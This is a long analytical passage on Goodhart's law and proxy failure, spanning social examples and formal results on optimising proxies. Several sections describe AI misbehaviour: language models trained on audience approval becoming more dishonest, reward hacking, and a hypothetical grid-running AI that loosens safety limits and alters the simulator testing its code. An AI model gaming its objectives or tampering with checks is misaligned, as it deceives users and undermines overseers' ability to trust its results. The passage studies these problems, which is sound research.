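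Nine of the ten rates rose, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou report the largest increase, 188.6 per cent, for Qwen in social media disinformation, where its rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Llama's rate on the same task fell, even though its posts became more popular with the audience. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often but beat its untrained version only 50.5 per cent of the time, so the extra dishonesty barely helped it.

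Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but doesn't show that dishonesty was the reason. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18 and 19 per cent on average. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

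The experiment is a better test of training on approval than of competition. Each model competed with its own drafts, and no company had to match a rival's lies to stay in business. A monopolist that trained a model on the same simulated preferences would have got the same model. The results fit proxy failure, with audience approval as the proxy for a good message, at least as well as they fit the bakery example. Honesty might also do better in a real market because, as El and Zou acknowledge, real users could check claims and penalise false ones.

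A decision by the AI company Anthropic is closer to a race between rivals. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires of itself as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that pauses alone, like a shop that closes alone on a Sunday, can lose business to a rival while the product stays on sale.

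The change shows that a company made its restraint depend on its competitors' position. It is weaker evidence that competition forced the change, because a company with no close rival would also lose money by pausing, and competitors are a convenient reason for not pausing. A stronger test would be whether a company with a clear lead paused when its safeguards fell short.

### How people escape the race

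*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, replies that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that making people only 95 per cent selfish would change the outlook. That little goodwill would not by itself solve the bakers' problem. Opening gains a family €100 and costs its neighbours €200, so the family would stay closed only if it gave each euro its neighbours lose more than half the weight of a euro it gains.

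The bakers face the same choice every week, which helps more. Suppose each family closes on Sundays until the other opens on one, and then opens every Sunday after that. The first family to open gains €100 once and then loses €100 in every later week. Even selfish bakers would keep to this arrangement if they expected to stay in business and could see whether the other shop was open.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had kept such arrangements going for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced it kept half of each fine. Farmers around Valencia in Spain had shared irrigation water for centuries under rules they made themselves. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended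 to have clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences.

The villagers of Törbel could still gain from an extra cow, so the rules contained the pressure without removing it. This is strong evidence against the view that only an all-powerful ruler can end a race. But Ostrom deliberately looked for long-lived cases, and she also described fisheries where users failed to agree or could not enforce their rules. Her work shows that people can escape a race and suggests what that takes, but it does not show how often they manage it. States and AI companies may also find it harder than villagers to check what their rivals are doing.

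The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Alexander in 2019, argued that competition is rarely total. Governments hand out corporate welfare, for example, but only in limited amounts, and scientists have worked together against poor statistical methods that had helped researchers publish. Alexander could accept all this, since he thought the present was an unusually comfortable period that technology would end. The survival of art and leisure so far cannot settle what happens later, but it does mean that the presence of rivals is not enough to predict a failure. One also has to know how much those rivals can lose and still survive, and whether anyone can hold them to a rule.

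In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished several reasons why systems stay bad. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from getting it right. They may be unable to get reliable information that somebody else has. Or a system may have faults in several places, so that no single party can improve it. In academic publishing, for example, researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities hire people who publish there, and the journals stay prestigious because they receive the best work. A researcher who moves alone to a better-run journal with no reputation may lose a job.

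This trap differs from the one on the bakers' street. If all researchers and universities switched to the new journal together, none would have a reason to switch back, so they need to coordinate only once. The bakers need a lasting rule, because each would be tempted to open again on the first Sunday after agreeing to close. Alexander's essay describes an extreme case of the researchers' problem, an imaginary country where people give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because everyone expects everyone else to kill anybody who stops. These people are not competing for anything, so less competition would not free them.

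## The case for several separate causes

Pluralists, who hold the third position, argue that schools, markets, planned economies and AI systems go wrong for different reasons, and that using a single name for all of them hides which reason applies where. They can accept that people in Hanoi farmed rats for a bounty and that rival bakeries can lose their Sundays off, but they deny that most other failures work like either case. Several of their arguments appear in the 20 commentaries published with the article by John and colleagues, sometimes from researchers who admired the article and wanted to extend it.

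### Whose goal counts

An account that fits every possible outcome cannot explain why one outcome occurred and not another. Pluralists think the proxy account may have this fault, because the person applying it decides what counts as the regulator, the agents and the goal.

The ecologist Peter Nonacs argued that two of John and colleagues' examples of proxy failure are not failures if the goal is defined differently. Newborn marsupials compete to reach their mother's teats, and strong arms help. John and colleagues counted this as proxy failure because a newborn that puts its growth into its arms may be less healthy later. Nonacs replied that a newborn gains nothing by winning a teat if it then dies before it can breed, so selection should settle on the best balance between strong arms and later survival, which is also what the mother needs. Similarly, a peacock's showy tail is a poor guide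 to healthy sons but a good guide to numerous grandchildren, which Nonacs took to be the peahen's real goal.

Tuomas Pernu generalised the point, writing that "one system's failure is another one's success." In addiction, he wrote, the dopamine system is working as it should, and we see a failure only because we judge it by the long-term aims of the whole person. To repair the theory, he proposed describing every case as two systems that adjust to each other, and he thought it reasonable to assume that this happens in all natural processes. But a failure that occurs in every natural process can hardly explain why one school did worse than another.

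John and colleagues accepted the premise. They replied that failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agent one chooses, and that one can always find a goal by which a system has succeeded. They denied that this makes the idea empty, and asked readers to imagine peafowl on a neighbouring island where a predator catches any male with an unusually large tail. Those birds would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know why some populations thrive and others die out, even if no individual peahen has made a mistake.

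This answer is good but limited. Whether a plant is a weed likewise depends on what the gardener wants, yet bindweed can still in fact be choking the beans. Choosing a goal causes no problem if people do it before they look at the outcome. That is easy in the Hanoi case, where the city said it wanted fewer rats. It is much harder for "capitalism" or "society", where nobody has declared a goal and the analyst has to supply one.

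John and colleagues also excluded some cases, which shows that their account does not fit everything. Ullman and Bridgers had suggested including deliberate misunderstandings, such as when a child who is told to put the tablet down places it on a table and keeps watching. John and colleagues doubted that such cases belonged, because the child is not trying to increase any quantity.

### Opposite remedies

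The original article covered only closed proxy failure, in which optimisation makes the proxy worse. Several commentators gave examples of measures that had been poor from the start, so John and colleagues added the category of open proxy failure. They called the distinction "key" because the two kinds can require opposite remedies. Relying more on the proxy may help to achieve the goal when the failure is open, but tends to make things worse when it is closed.

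Their dispute with Konrad Szocik shows why this matters. Szocik argued that policies against sexism and racism mostly aim at a proxy, the share of women or non-white people in positions of power. He wrote that more women hold such positions than before, yet harassment and pay gaps persist, there are new restrictions on abortion, and the benefits go mainly to able-bodied white women. He still wanted more women and minorities in power for other reasons, but he concluded that the proxy was flawed and that these policies needed new proxies.

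John and colleagues thought that most of his arguments described open failure. A quota in a Western institution does nothing for women in countries without one, but this is a reason to use quotas more widely. They believed the overall evidence strongly suggested that quotas help. One study they cited, Chattopadhyay and Duflo's *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), examined village councils in India, some of which had been chosen at random to have their leadership reserved for women. The reserved councils invested more in things that village women had asked for, such as drinking water. This is good evidence that a quota can change policy, though it does not show that sexism declined.

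They also conceded that quotas could fail in the closed way. Colleagues may dismiss an appointee as a quota hire, and people who see the numbers rise may believe the problem is solved and stop working on it. If these effects were large, stricter quotas would do harm. So the general theory isn't enough to decide whether to tighten a quota or drop it, and somebody has to measure whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

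The advice about open failure is also conditional. Relying more on a poor measure helps only if the measure has some connection with the goal and people are not yet exploiting the gap between the two. For example, it would not help to put more trust in a bathroom scale with a worn spring.

Sometimes the same facts fit both categories. Higgins and colleagues complained that psychologists routinely use tests without enough evidence that the tests measure what they are supposed to. John and colleagues first classed this as open failure, since a psychologist's wish to understand a trait does not spoil the test for it. They then noted that it becomes closed failure under a slightly different framing, in which the goal is to publish valid results and competition for space in journals may favour simple scores over accurate ones. Researchers could investigate whether that competition has made the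 tests worse by comparing tests from before and after it grew, and the classification should wait for the result.

The theory was extended to include open failures, which optimisation does not cause. Each one therefore counts against the claim that optimisation pressure is the common root, even though it now has the same name as the rat farms.

### Lists that contain only failures

The article's 24 examples are all failures, and its table of them has a column for who claimed each failure. Such a list cannot show how often pressure on a proxy does harm. The 24 failures would be 80 per cent of the total if people had put pressure on proxies in 30 cases, but only 0.08 per cent if they had done so in 30,000.

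John and colleagues claim only that failure is a risk, so they do not strictly need to know how often it happens, but anyone who concludes from their list that institutions should use fewer targets does. John and colleagues also took the many new examples in the commentaries as a sign that proxy failure extends far beyond the cases they had reviewed. This is weak support, because researchers who comment on an article about proxy failure will mostly contribute examples of it.

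In one commentary, Nonacs described a proxy that survives heavy cheating. Many poisonous animals have bright colours that warn predators away, and many harmless species have evolved to copy them. The signal can become very inaccurate, yet the system rarely collapses, because a predator that ignores the warning may be severely harmed. Nonacs concluded that a signal's success depends on how much harm mistakes cause and who suffers it. A list of failures would omit this case, which offers a clue to what protects a proxy.

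Defenders of the proxy account can reply that failures also go unrecorded because, as Braganza noted, people often judge a system by the proxy itself. Milind Watve thought this had happened in research on type 2 diabetes, where, in his view, papers, grants and awards count as success even though researchers have not managed to prevent or cure the disease. Many doctors would dispute this harsh verdict, but the general point still holds. Schemes that fail quickly may also disappear before anyone writes about them.

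A researcher could correct both biases by taking every target that hospitals in one country introduced in a given year, without knowing how any of them turned out, and then checking each against a separate measure of patients' health. The objection applies equally to the competition account, since Alexander's 14 examples were also all failures.

### Too little optimisation

Some problems persist because hardly anybody is trying to solve them. In 1995 the manufacturer of eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness, stopped making it because most patients were poor people in rural Africa and treating them brought little profit. Production resumed in 2001, after the World Health Organization and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for it. The patients needed somebody to push harder to increase a simple number, the supply of doses.

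Other problems persist because too many people can block a solution. Michael Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) describes Moscow shops that stood empty after the end of communism while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several parties held rights over each shop, and any of them could block its use. Suppose a shop is worth 100 roubles a month to a tenant, and six parties each demand 20 for their consent. The tenant would have to pay 120, so the shop stays empty and all six get nothing.

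A collective-action trap is a fair explanation of the Moscow shops. If each party had asked for 15 roubles, the total would have been 90, the shop would have opened, and everyone would have gained. Pursuing revenue less keenly would also have helped. The case is different when an official blocks a project because approving it would bring blame if it went badly and no credit if it went well. No rival is forcing the official to refuse. The proxy account could plausibly explain the refusal where superiors count complaints as a proxy for bad decisions, because refusing everything keeps complaints down. But it does not cover a problem that nobody is paying attention to.

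The missing drug is harder for either single account to explain. John and colleagues list profit as a proxy for prosperity and wellbeing, and profit never reflected the needs of people who could not pay, so they could call this an open failure. But those people were poor before any drug company optimised anything, and a company that cared less about profit would have been no more likely to make the drug unless it cared about something else instead.

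The comparison with overfitting allows for failures caused by too little pressure. In the seedling example, the gardener who averaged her readings was 2.5 centimetres out, because the average ignored the plant's growth. Statisticians call this *underfitting*. The straight line fitted the readings more closely and was more accurate. If institutions resemble statistical models, some should be under too little pressure, and reducing it further would make them worse.

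### Harms that somebody wanted

Both single-cause accounts deal mainly with outcomes that the people in charge did not want. But many harms benefit someone. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river to save money imposes an externality on people downstream, but no measure has misled the owner, who intended to save money and did.

Academic publishing is a less obvious case. Everyone with the power to replace citation counts as a measure has some reason to keep them. A journal's prestige depends on how often researchers cite its papers, and a researcher's career depends on the prestige of the journals that publish their work. Watve noted that journals and researchers therefore gain from inflated citation counts, and that universities and funders gain as well, because counting citations saves them from having to read the research. According to John and colleagues, commercial publishers make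 profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent.

Robertson and colleagues cited press reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, considered changing its algorithms to show less content that was "bad for the world" but decided against it because people spent less time on the platform. If Meta's goal was to give users what they valued, time spent had failed as a measure of success. But if the goal was revenue, the measure was working well, and the harm came from a conflict between the company's interests and everyone else's.

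John and colleagues agreed with much of this. They wrote that proxies in social systems very often help keep power structures in place, with a noble goal such as justice serving mainly to make the proxy look legitimate. They added that such a proxy can still bring people closer to the goal, so the sensible response is to improve it. That may be good advice, but it assumes that whoever controls the proxy wants to improve it.

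One way to tell the explanations apart is to look at how the people in charge respond when shown that their measure no longer tracks the stated goal. They should want a better measure if the old one had misled them, but they will probably keep it if they benefit from the gap. Meta's decision fits the second explanation, but fear of losing users to rivals could have led to the same decision, so this case alone cannot distinguish a conflict of interest from a competitive trap.

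A conflict between regulator and agents may also explain some of the gaming. The commentator Fernández-Dols described an experiment in which participants gamed instructions they saw as arbitrarily imposed, but stopped when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair. If this held more widely, regulators could reduce gaming without reducing the rewards. It would also support Vann's political reading of Hanoi, in which Vietnamese people had little reason to help a colonial government control rats.

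### When a shared pattern explains

Philosophers of science have written about the closely related question of whether bringing many facts under one description explains them. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that explaining something differs from making it familiar or expected. Most of us are familiar with refrigerators but have no idea why they work. A barometer can give good reason to expect a storm without explaining why the storm comes.

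People often use Goodhart's law to predict failures without explaining them. Someone who hears that a hospital has a new waiting-time target may rightly expect trouble but still not know what the staff will do, or why.

Friedman argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules explains several gas laws that scientists would otherwise have to take as given. The proxy account meets this standard only if it replaces some of the separate explanations of rat farms, drugs and exam grades. If each case still needs its own full explanation, the account has grouped the facts without reducing how many we have to take as given.

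Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, argued along related lines that a good body of explanations derives many conclusions from a few patterns of argument. He saw that this was too easy to satisfy, since the pattern "this is so, therefore this is so" covers every fact. He therefore also required a pattern to be stringent, meaning that few arguments can fit it. "It failed because people optimised a measure that differed from the goal" is not very stringent, especially if one may choose the goal afterwards. It is more stringent if one adds that agents had an easy way to raise the measure, that they turned to it after the reward was introduced, and that progress towards the goal then lagged behind the measure. Fewer cases fit this longer pattern, but it gives much more information about those that do. *Explanatory unification and conceptualization* (2015) summarises a debate in which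 critics objected that, without some such requirement, it is hard to tell explaining from classifying.

Kitcher's work can also be used to defend single accounts. Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, described a party trick in which someone appears to knot a telephone cord around a pair of scissors. The victim can free the scissors only by making a particular twist at the start. A complete record of the victim's movements would be true but would omit that the shape of the tangle makes any attempt without that twist fail. Pluralists who ask for the detailed history of each failure may be making the same mistake. If every bounty with certain features invites fraud, the details of one rat farmer's life add little to the explanation.

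Kitcher's other example is a successful unifying theory. Suppose a city's hospitals record about 104 newborn boys for every 100 girls, decade after decade. Kitcher thought natural selection explained this better than tracing the causes of each birth would. Selection favours roughly equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age. If adult women were scarce, parents of daughters would on average have more grandchildren, and an inherited tendency to have daughters would spread. Since more boys than girls die before adulthood, equal numbers of adults require more boys at birth.

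Natural selection unifies biology partly because it rules out some outcomes. For example, it implies that a large human population could not stay at two adult men per woman for many generations unless something unusual kept it there. Darwin wrote that his theory would be false if any species were proved to have a feature formed solely for the good of another species.

It is less clear what the proxy account rules out. John and colleagues sum it up in several propositions, one of which is that a proxy diverges from its goal when nothing counterbalances or constrains the pressure on it. Taken alone, this can never be wrong, because one can always say that the constraints were too weak if the proxy fails and strong enough if it holds. Critics have made a similar complaint about the phrase "survival of the fittest", and biologists can answer it by working out in advance which traits should help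 an animal in a given environment. The proxy account also needs predictions that can be worked out in advance. Its prediction that failure will be worst where little threatens the regulator is a good start, since one can judge how secure a public body is before looking at its statistics.

### Where the positions part

The three positions differ on whether pressure on a proxy *generally* harms the goal. Sohl-Dickstein thought that enough pressure does, John and colleagues claim only a risk that the proxy and the goal will diverge, and pluralists expect pressure to help in some places and hurt in others. Researchers can work out mathematically which assumptions lead to harm, but to learn how often those assumptions hold, they need a sample that includes successes as well as failures.

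They also disagree about how much of the harm in the best-known cases came from this source. A cause can be real but account for little of the harm, as cheating by hunters may have done at Fort Benning. Settling the question for schools or social media requires estimating what would have happened without the target, or without the rivals.

A third disagreement is about whether changing the pressure changes the harm. If optimisation pressure is the common root, changing it should change the harm in several fields at once. On the competition account, harm should fall when rivals have less to gain from beating each other, even if every measure stays the same. Pluralists expect some harms to shrink, others to stay the same, and neglected problems to get worse.

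Finally, a single-cause account should rule out some outcomes. If the proxy account is right, the gap between score and goal should not widen where agents can raise the score only by doing the job well. If the competition account is right, a race should not continue at full strength after one company has bought all its rivals. Pluralists also need to make claims that could prove false, because "there are many causes" is compatible with any set of failures. They need to say which cause is at work in a given case, and which remedy should therefore fail.

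## What the mathematics proves about optimising a proxy

Economists and computer scientists have worked out what must be true for optimising a proxy to harm the goal. A small example illustrates most of the ideas.

Suppose a translation agency wants fast, accurate work. A translator puts effort x into speed and effort y into accuracy, and can manage any combination where x² + y² = 2. The agency can count pages but can't easily check accuracy, so it pays for x. The table shows what happens as the translator moves from all accuracy to all speed. The last three columns give the value of the work if clients care more about accuracy, about both equally, or more about speed.

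| Speed x | Accuracy y | Goal x + 2y | Goal x + y | Goal 2x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.63 | 1.26 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 1.90 | 3.16 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

If accuracy counts double, the goal rises from 2.83 to 3.16 and then falls to 1.41, half its value before the agency paid for speed, as the strong version of Goodhart's law predicts. If the two count equally, the goal rises to 2 and then falls back to its starting value. If speed counts double, the goal ends at twice its starting value, though it would have been higher if the agency had stopped a little earlier. The translator, the proxy and the pressure are the same in all three cases, so whether the strong version holds depends on the weights.

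The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on the starting point. If clients care equally about speed and accuracy and the translator begins with one unit of each, any push towards speed does harm from the first step.

A reader proposed the x + y version in a comment on *Constructing Goodhart*, an online post about how hard it is to build a model in which optimising a proxy is worse than doing nothing. A reply pointed out that the translator faces the trade-off only at the limit of what they can do. A half-idle translator can work faster without becoming less accurate, like the idle teacher whose pupils gained from a bonus. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that real organisations are usually at the limit, because everyone agrees to improvements that have no downside and people make them early. This is plausible for a well-run factory but less so for a neglected public office.

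The same proxy can also be good for one decision and bad for another. In the post's example, a factory counts the nails it makes. Extra machines produce more nails of the same kind, so the count is a sound guide to how many machines to buy. A smaller mould also produces more nails, but smaller ones, so the count is a poor guide to choosing moulds.

### Four mechanisms under one name

The translator example involves only one mechanism, a trade-off between something measured and something unmeasured. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal.

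The *regressional* variant comes from noise. A company hires using a test on which each score is ability plus luck. If ability and luck are normally distributed and vary equally between candidates, someone who scores 20 points above average will typically have ability only 10 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. But the effect is mild, since the candidates with the highest scores are still the best to hire.

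In the *extremal* variant, selection goes beyond the range in which people observed the relationship. For example, wind speed varies with height differently in the lower atmosphere than it does higher up. Someone who learned the rule near the ground and then picked the greatest possible height would be using it where it no longer applied.

In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A company that measures the wind in a valley and then fills the valley with windmills will get less power than it calculated, because the windmills slow the wind.

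The *adversarial* variant needs another party with different aims. Hanoi's rat breeders are an example.

These differences count against a single mechanism. The first two variants can occur without anyone responding to the proxy, but the fourth requires someone who does. The remedies differ too. Averaging several tests would reduce the effect of luck in the company's case, but paying for several body parts per rat would not have stopped anyone from breeding rats.

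In all four, optimising the proxy harder tends to widen the gap between the result the proxy suggests and the result the regulator gets. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the four often occur together. This is fair support for treating optimisation pressure as a common cause of divergence, but much weaker support for treating it as a common cause of harm, because less pressure doesn't always help. A company that responded to noisy tests by hiring at random would remove the gap between promised and actual performance, but it would hire worse staff.

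### Why a weak incentive can be the best one

Economists had a precise account of the translator's problem long before AI researchers took it up. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. The worker dislikes uncertain pay, and effort on one task can make effort on another more tiring. If there are two tasks and the employer can measure only one, the best bonus per unit of measured work is:

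bonus = (value of the measured work − value of the other work it displaces) ÷ (1 + cost of risk)

The cost of risk is higher when luck affects the measure more and when the worker dislikes uncertainty more. If an extra unit of measured work is worth €30 and displaces half a unit of other work worth €40 per unit, the top line is 30 − 20, or €10, and the cost of risk reduces the bonus further. If it displaced a whole unit, the top line would be 30 − 40, or −€10. The employer should then pay no bonus, and would even gain by discouraging the measured work.

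Employers have two reasons to keep incentives weak. The first is that a noisy measure makes a bonus expensive, because the worker wants compensation for the risk. The second is that a worker who earns a bonus on one task loses money by neglecting it, and so neglects the others. Holmström and Milgrom used the second reason to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the job.

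The argument holds only if workers will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. If nobody made any effort under a fixed wage, removing the bonus would leave the employer with nothing. The tasks must also compete for workers' effort. When work on one task makes the other easier, as reading practice may help with history, a bonus for the first improves both.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the strong version of Goodhart's law can never occur, because the employer knows what the bonus displaces and can always set the bonus to zero. It could occur only if the employer misjudged the displacement or couldn't cut the bonus, perhaps because rival employers would attract its staff. The model is therefore consistent with both single-cause accounts, and also with ordinary mistakes by management.

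*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares contracts to the objectives that designers give AI systems. In both cases, someone has to turn what they want into terms that can guide another's behaviour, and the terms don't capture all of it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem of incompleteness. In the model, several things contribute to a person's utility and compete for limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely makes overall utility arbitrarily low. Utility can't fall that far in the translator example, because accuracy cannot drop below zero and speed always keeps some value.

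Suppose someone maximises food as a proxy for wellbeing, which also depends on water. Let x be food and y be water, with x + y = 2, and let wellbeing be ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. With one unit of each, wellbeing is 0. Raising food to 1.9 lowers wellbeing to −1.7. Wellbeing is −3.9 at 1.99 and −6.2 at 1.999, and it falls without limit as food approaches 2, because no amount of food makes up for having no water.

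How much this result matters depends on how many real goals resemble food and water and how many resemble speed and accuracy. The result also concerns optimisation that continues without end, and most institutions stop optimising well before that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome improves if the person can update the proxy over time, as a school might when it notices that nobody teaches music any more.

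### When large errors take over

Another line of work studies errors in the measure rather than trade-offs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Optimising harder means choosing from a smaller top fraction of candidates ranked by M. The effect on G depends mainly on the *tails* of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how common extreme values are. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is twice as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy one, since some people are thousands of times richer than the average.

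Suppose 10,000 essays have true marks spread evenly from 0 to 100, and clerical slips add 100 points to the recorded marks of ten essays at random. If a judge picks the top thousand by recorded mark, their true average is about 95, so the slips hardly matter. In the top twenty, half the essays are there by mistake, and the true average is about 75. The top ten are all there by mistake, and their true average is around 50, no better than if the judge had picked at random.

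The goal rose and then fell back to where it started, but not below it. It would have fallen further only if the slips had favoured bad essays. For example, if clerks misread only the least legible scripts, and those were mostly poor, the top ten would be worse than a random ten.

The table gives the main results for particular distributions, including two where the error depends on the goal. An exponential distribution has a moderately thin tail, and a power law has a heavy one.

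| Goal | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | Goal keeps rising, more slowly than the proxy |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Goal rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Goal rises, then falls back to its unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent | Proxy becomes an excellent guide |
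| Exponential below zero, with no minimum | Power law, heaviest where the goal is worst | Goal falls without limit |
| Exponential above zero | Power law, largest where the goal is low | Goal falls towards zero, its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any case in which higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers. This is easier to satisfy than the strong version of Goodhart's law, which requires the goal to end up worse than with no selection. Only the last two rows of the table meet this stricter requirement, and in both the largest errors occur where the goal is low.

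Heavy-tailed errors can make even a very good proxy unsafe for strict selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such errors is that selecting fewer than about half the candidates can be counterproductive when the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, their rough limit at 0.99 would allow selecting as few as one candidate in tens of billions. Two proxies with the same correlation with the goal can therefore differ enormously in how strictly they can safely be used for selection.

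The last row of the table comes from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. The paper adds a "benign" category, in which the proxy becomes a weaker guide to the differences between top scorers while the goal keeps rising. This happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. The expected goal then eventually rises in proportion to the proxy, so optimisation pressure never becomes harmful.

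Their other result shows why it is unsafe to judge by tails alone. In the last row, a *lighter* tail makes the goal fall faster because of how the errors are linked to the goal. That link can matter as much as the size of the errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the system has shown. The test used to choose between 100,000 versions of the system underestimated how easily the user became hooked. Test score and true performance had a correlation of 0.8 across the versions, but the version that did best on the test had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They say this simple example is not compelling evidence that the law applies in practice, which is right, since they chose the user's psychology themselves.

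Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much bolder conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down what people want from general-purpose AI, so nobody can know the tail of the error distribution or predict when more optimisation will start to do harm. They regard harm as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Not knowing how heavy the tail is gives a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy or that the worst errors fall where the goal's value is low. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful and that more optimisation does not always reduce performance. People who set a limit without knowing the breaking point could also set it far too low and lose the improvement that further optimisation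 would have brought.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the goal. The paper shows that when an agent can choose any policy, including policies that choose some actions at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the goal does, unless the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value.

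A proxy can fail this test even if it ranks every outcome correctly. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are truly worth 10, 9 and 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 1 and 0. An agent that always produces B gets a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 9. If it switches to a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of A and an 80 per cent chance of C, its expected proxy score rises to 2 and its expected true value falls to 2.

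Skalse and colleagues proved that safe and useful proxies do exist if the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies. Suppose it can only produce A, B or C for certain, and the proxy is a pass mark that gives A and B one point and C none. Any change that raises the score replaces C with A or B, which are both better, so the proxy is safe, and it is much simpler than the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a technical condition, which excludes lists whose policies differ along only one line.

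This theorem proves only that some harmful step exists, and an optimiser may never take it. In the example with the gamble, always producing A gets the highest proxy score and is also the best policy for the goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive, and argues that a definition of reward hacking should start from a reasonable proxy and set a threshold for how bad the true result must be to count.

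*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to prove that harm *will* follow, which requires stronger assumptions. It compares a very capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy with an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or what people want. The ignorant agent is harmless because it is incompetent, like a robot with random controls that falls over and stays there. The capable agent can bring about extreme outcomes. In the paper's example, an AI system that runs an electricity grid is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator that tests its code.

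They prove that the capable agent can do acceptably well only if its proxy contains a minimum amount of information about what people want. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent needs in case the first few are unattainable. For a system that maintains a company's software, they suggest this would be terabytes multiplied by millions or billions, which nobody could supply.

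The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a capable agent with an unrelated objective would do far worse than the ignorant one, which is roughly what people who doubt such catastrophes dispute. The second is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so learning that people dislike a ten-minute blackout would tell the agent nothing about an eleven-minute one. Marklund and colleagues relax this second assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays huge. But an agent in their model still cannot learn anything about one group from another, which people do all the time.

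They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that does better than having no information, provided the agent pursues it weakly enough. The first column of the translator's results shows the same pattern, in which a little pressure helps but too much does harm.

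### Measuring the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a curve in language models. Developers often train these models with a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The reward model is the proxy, and what people prefer is the goal. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They called its scores "gold" and trained smaller reward models to imitate it.

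They then applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes answers the proxy scores highly. To measure the pressure, they used the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the new answers have moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score:

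best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement over the original model, α reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at an improvement of 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the improvement would fall to 1.16. It would take roughly 200 billion answers to bring the improvement down to zero, so a curve can turn downwards long before it reaches the strong version of Goodhart's law.

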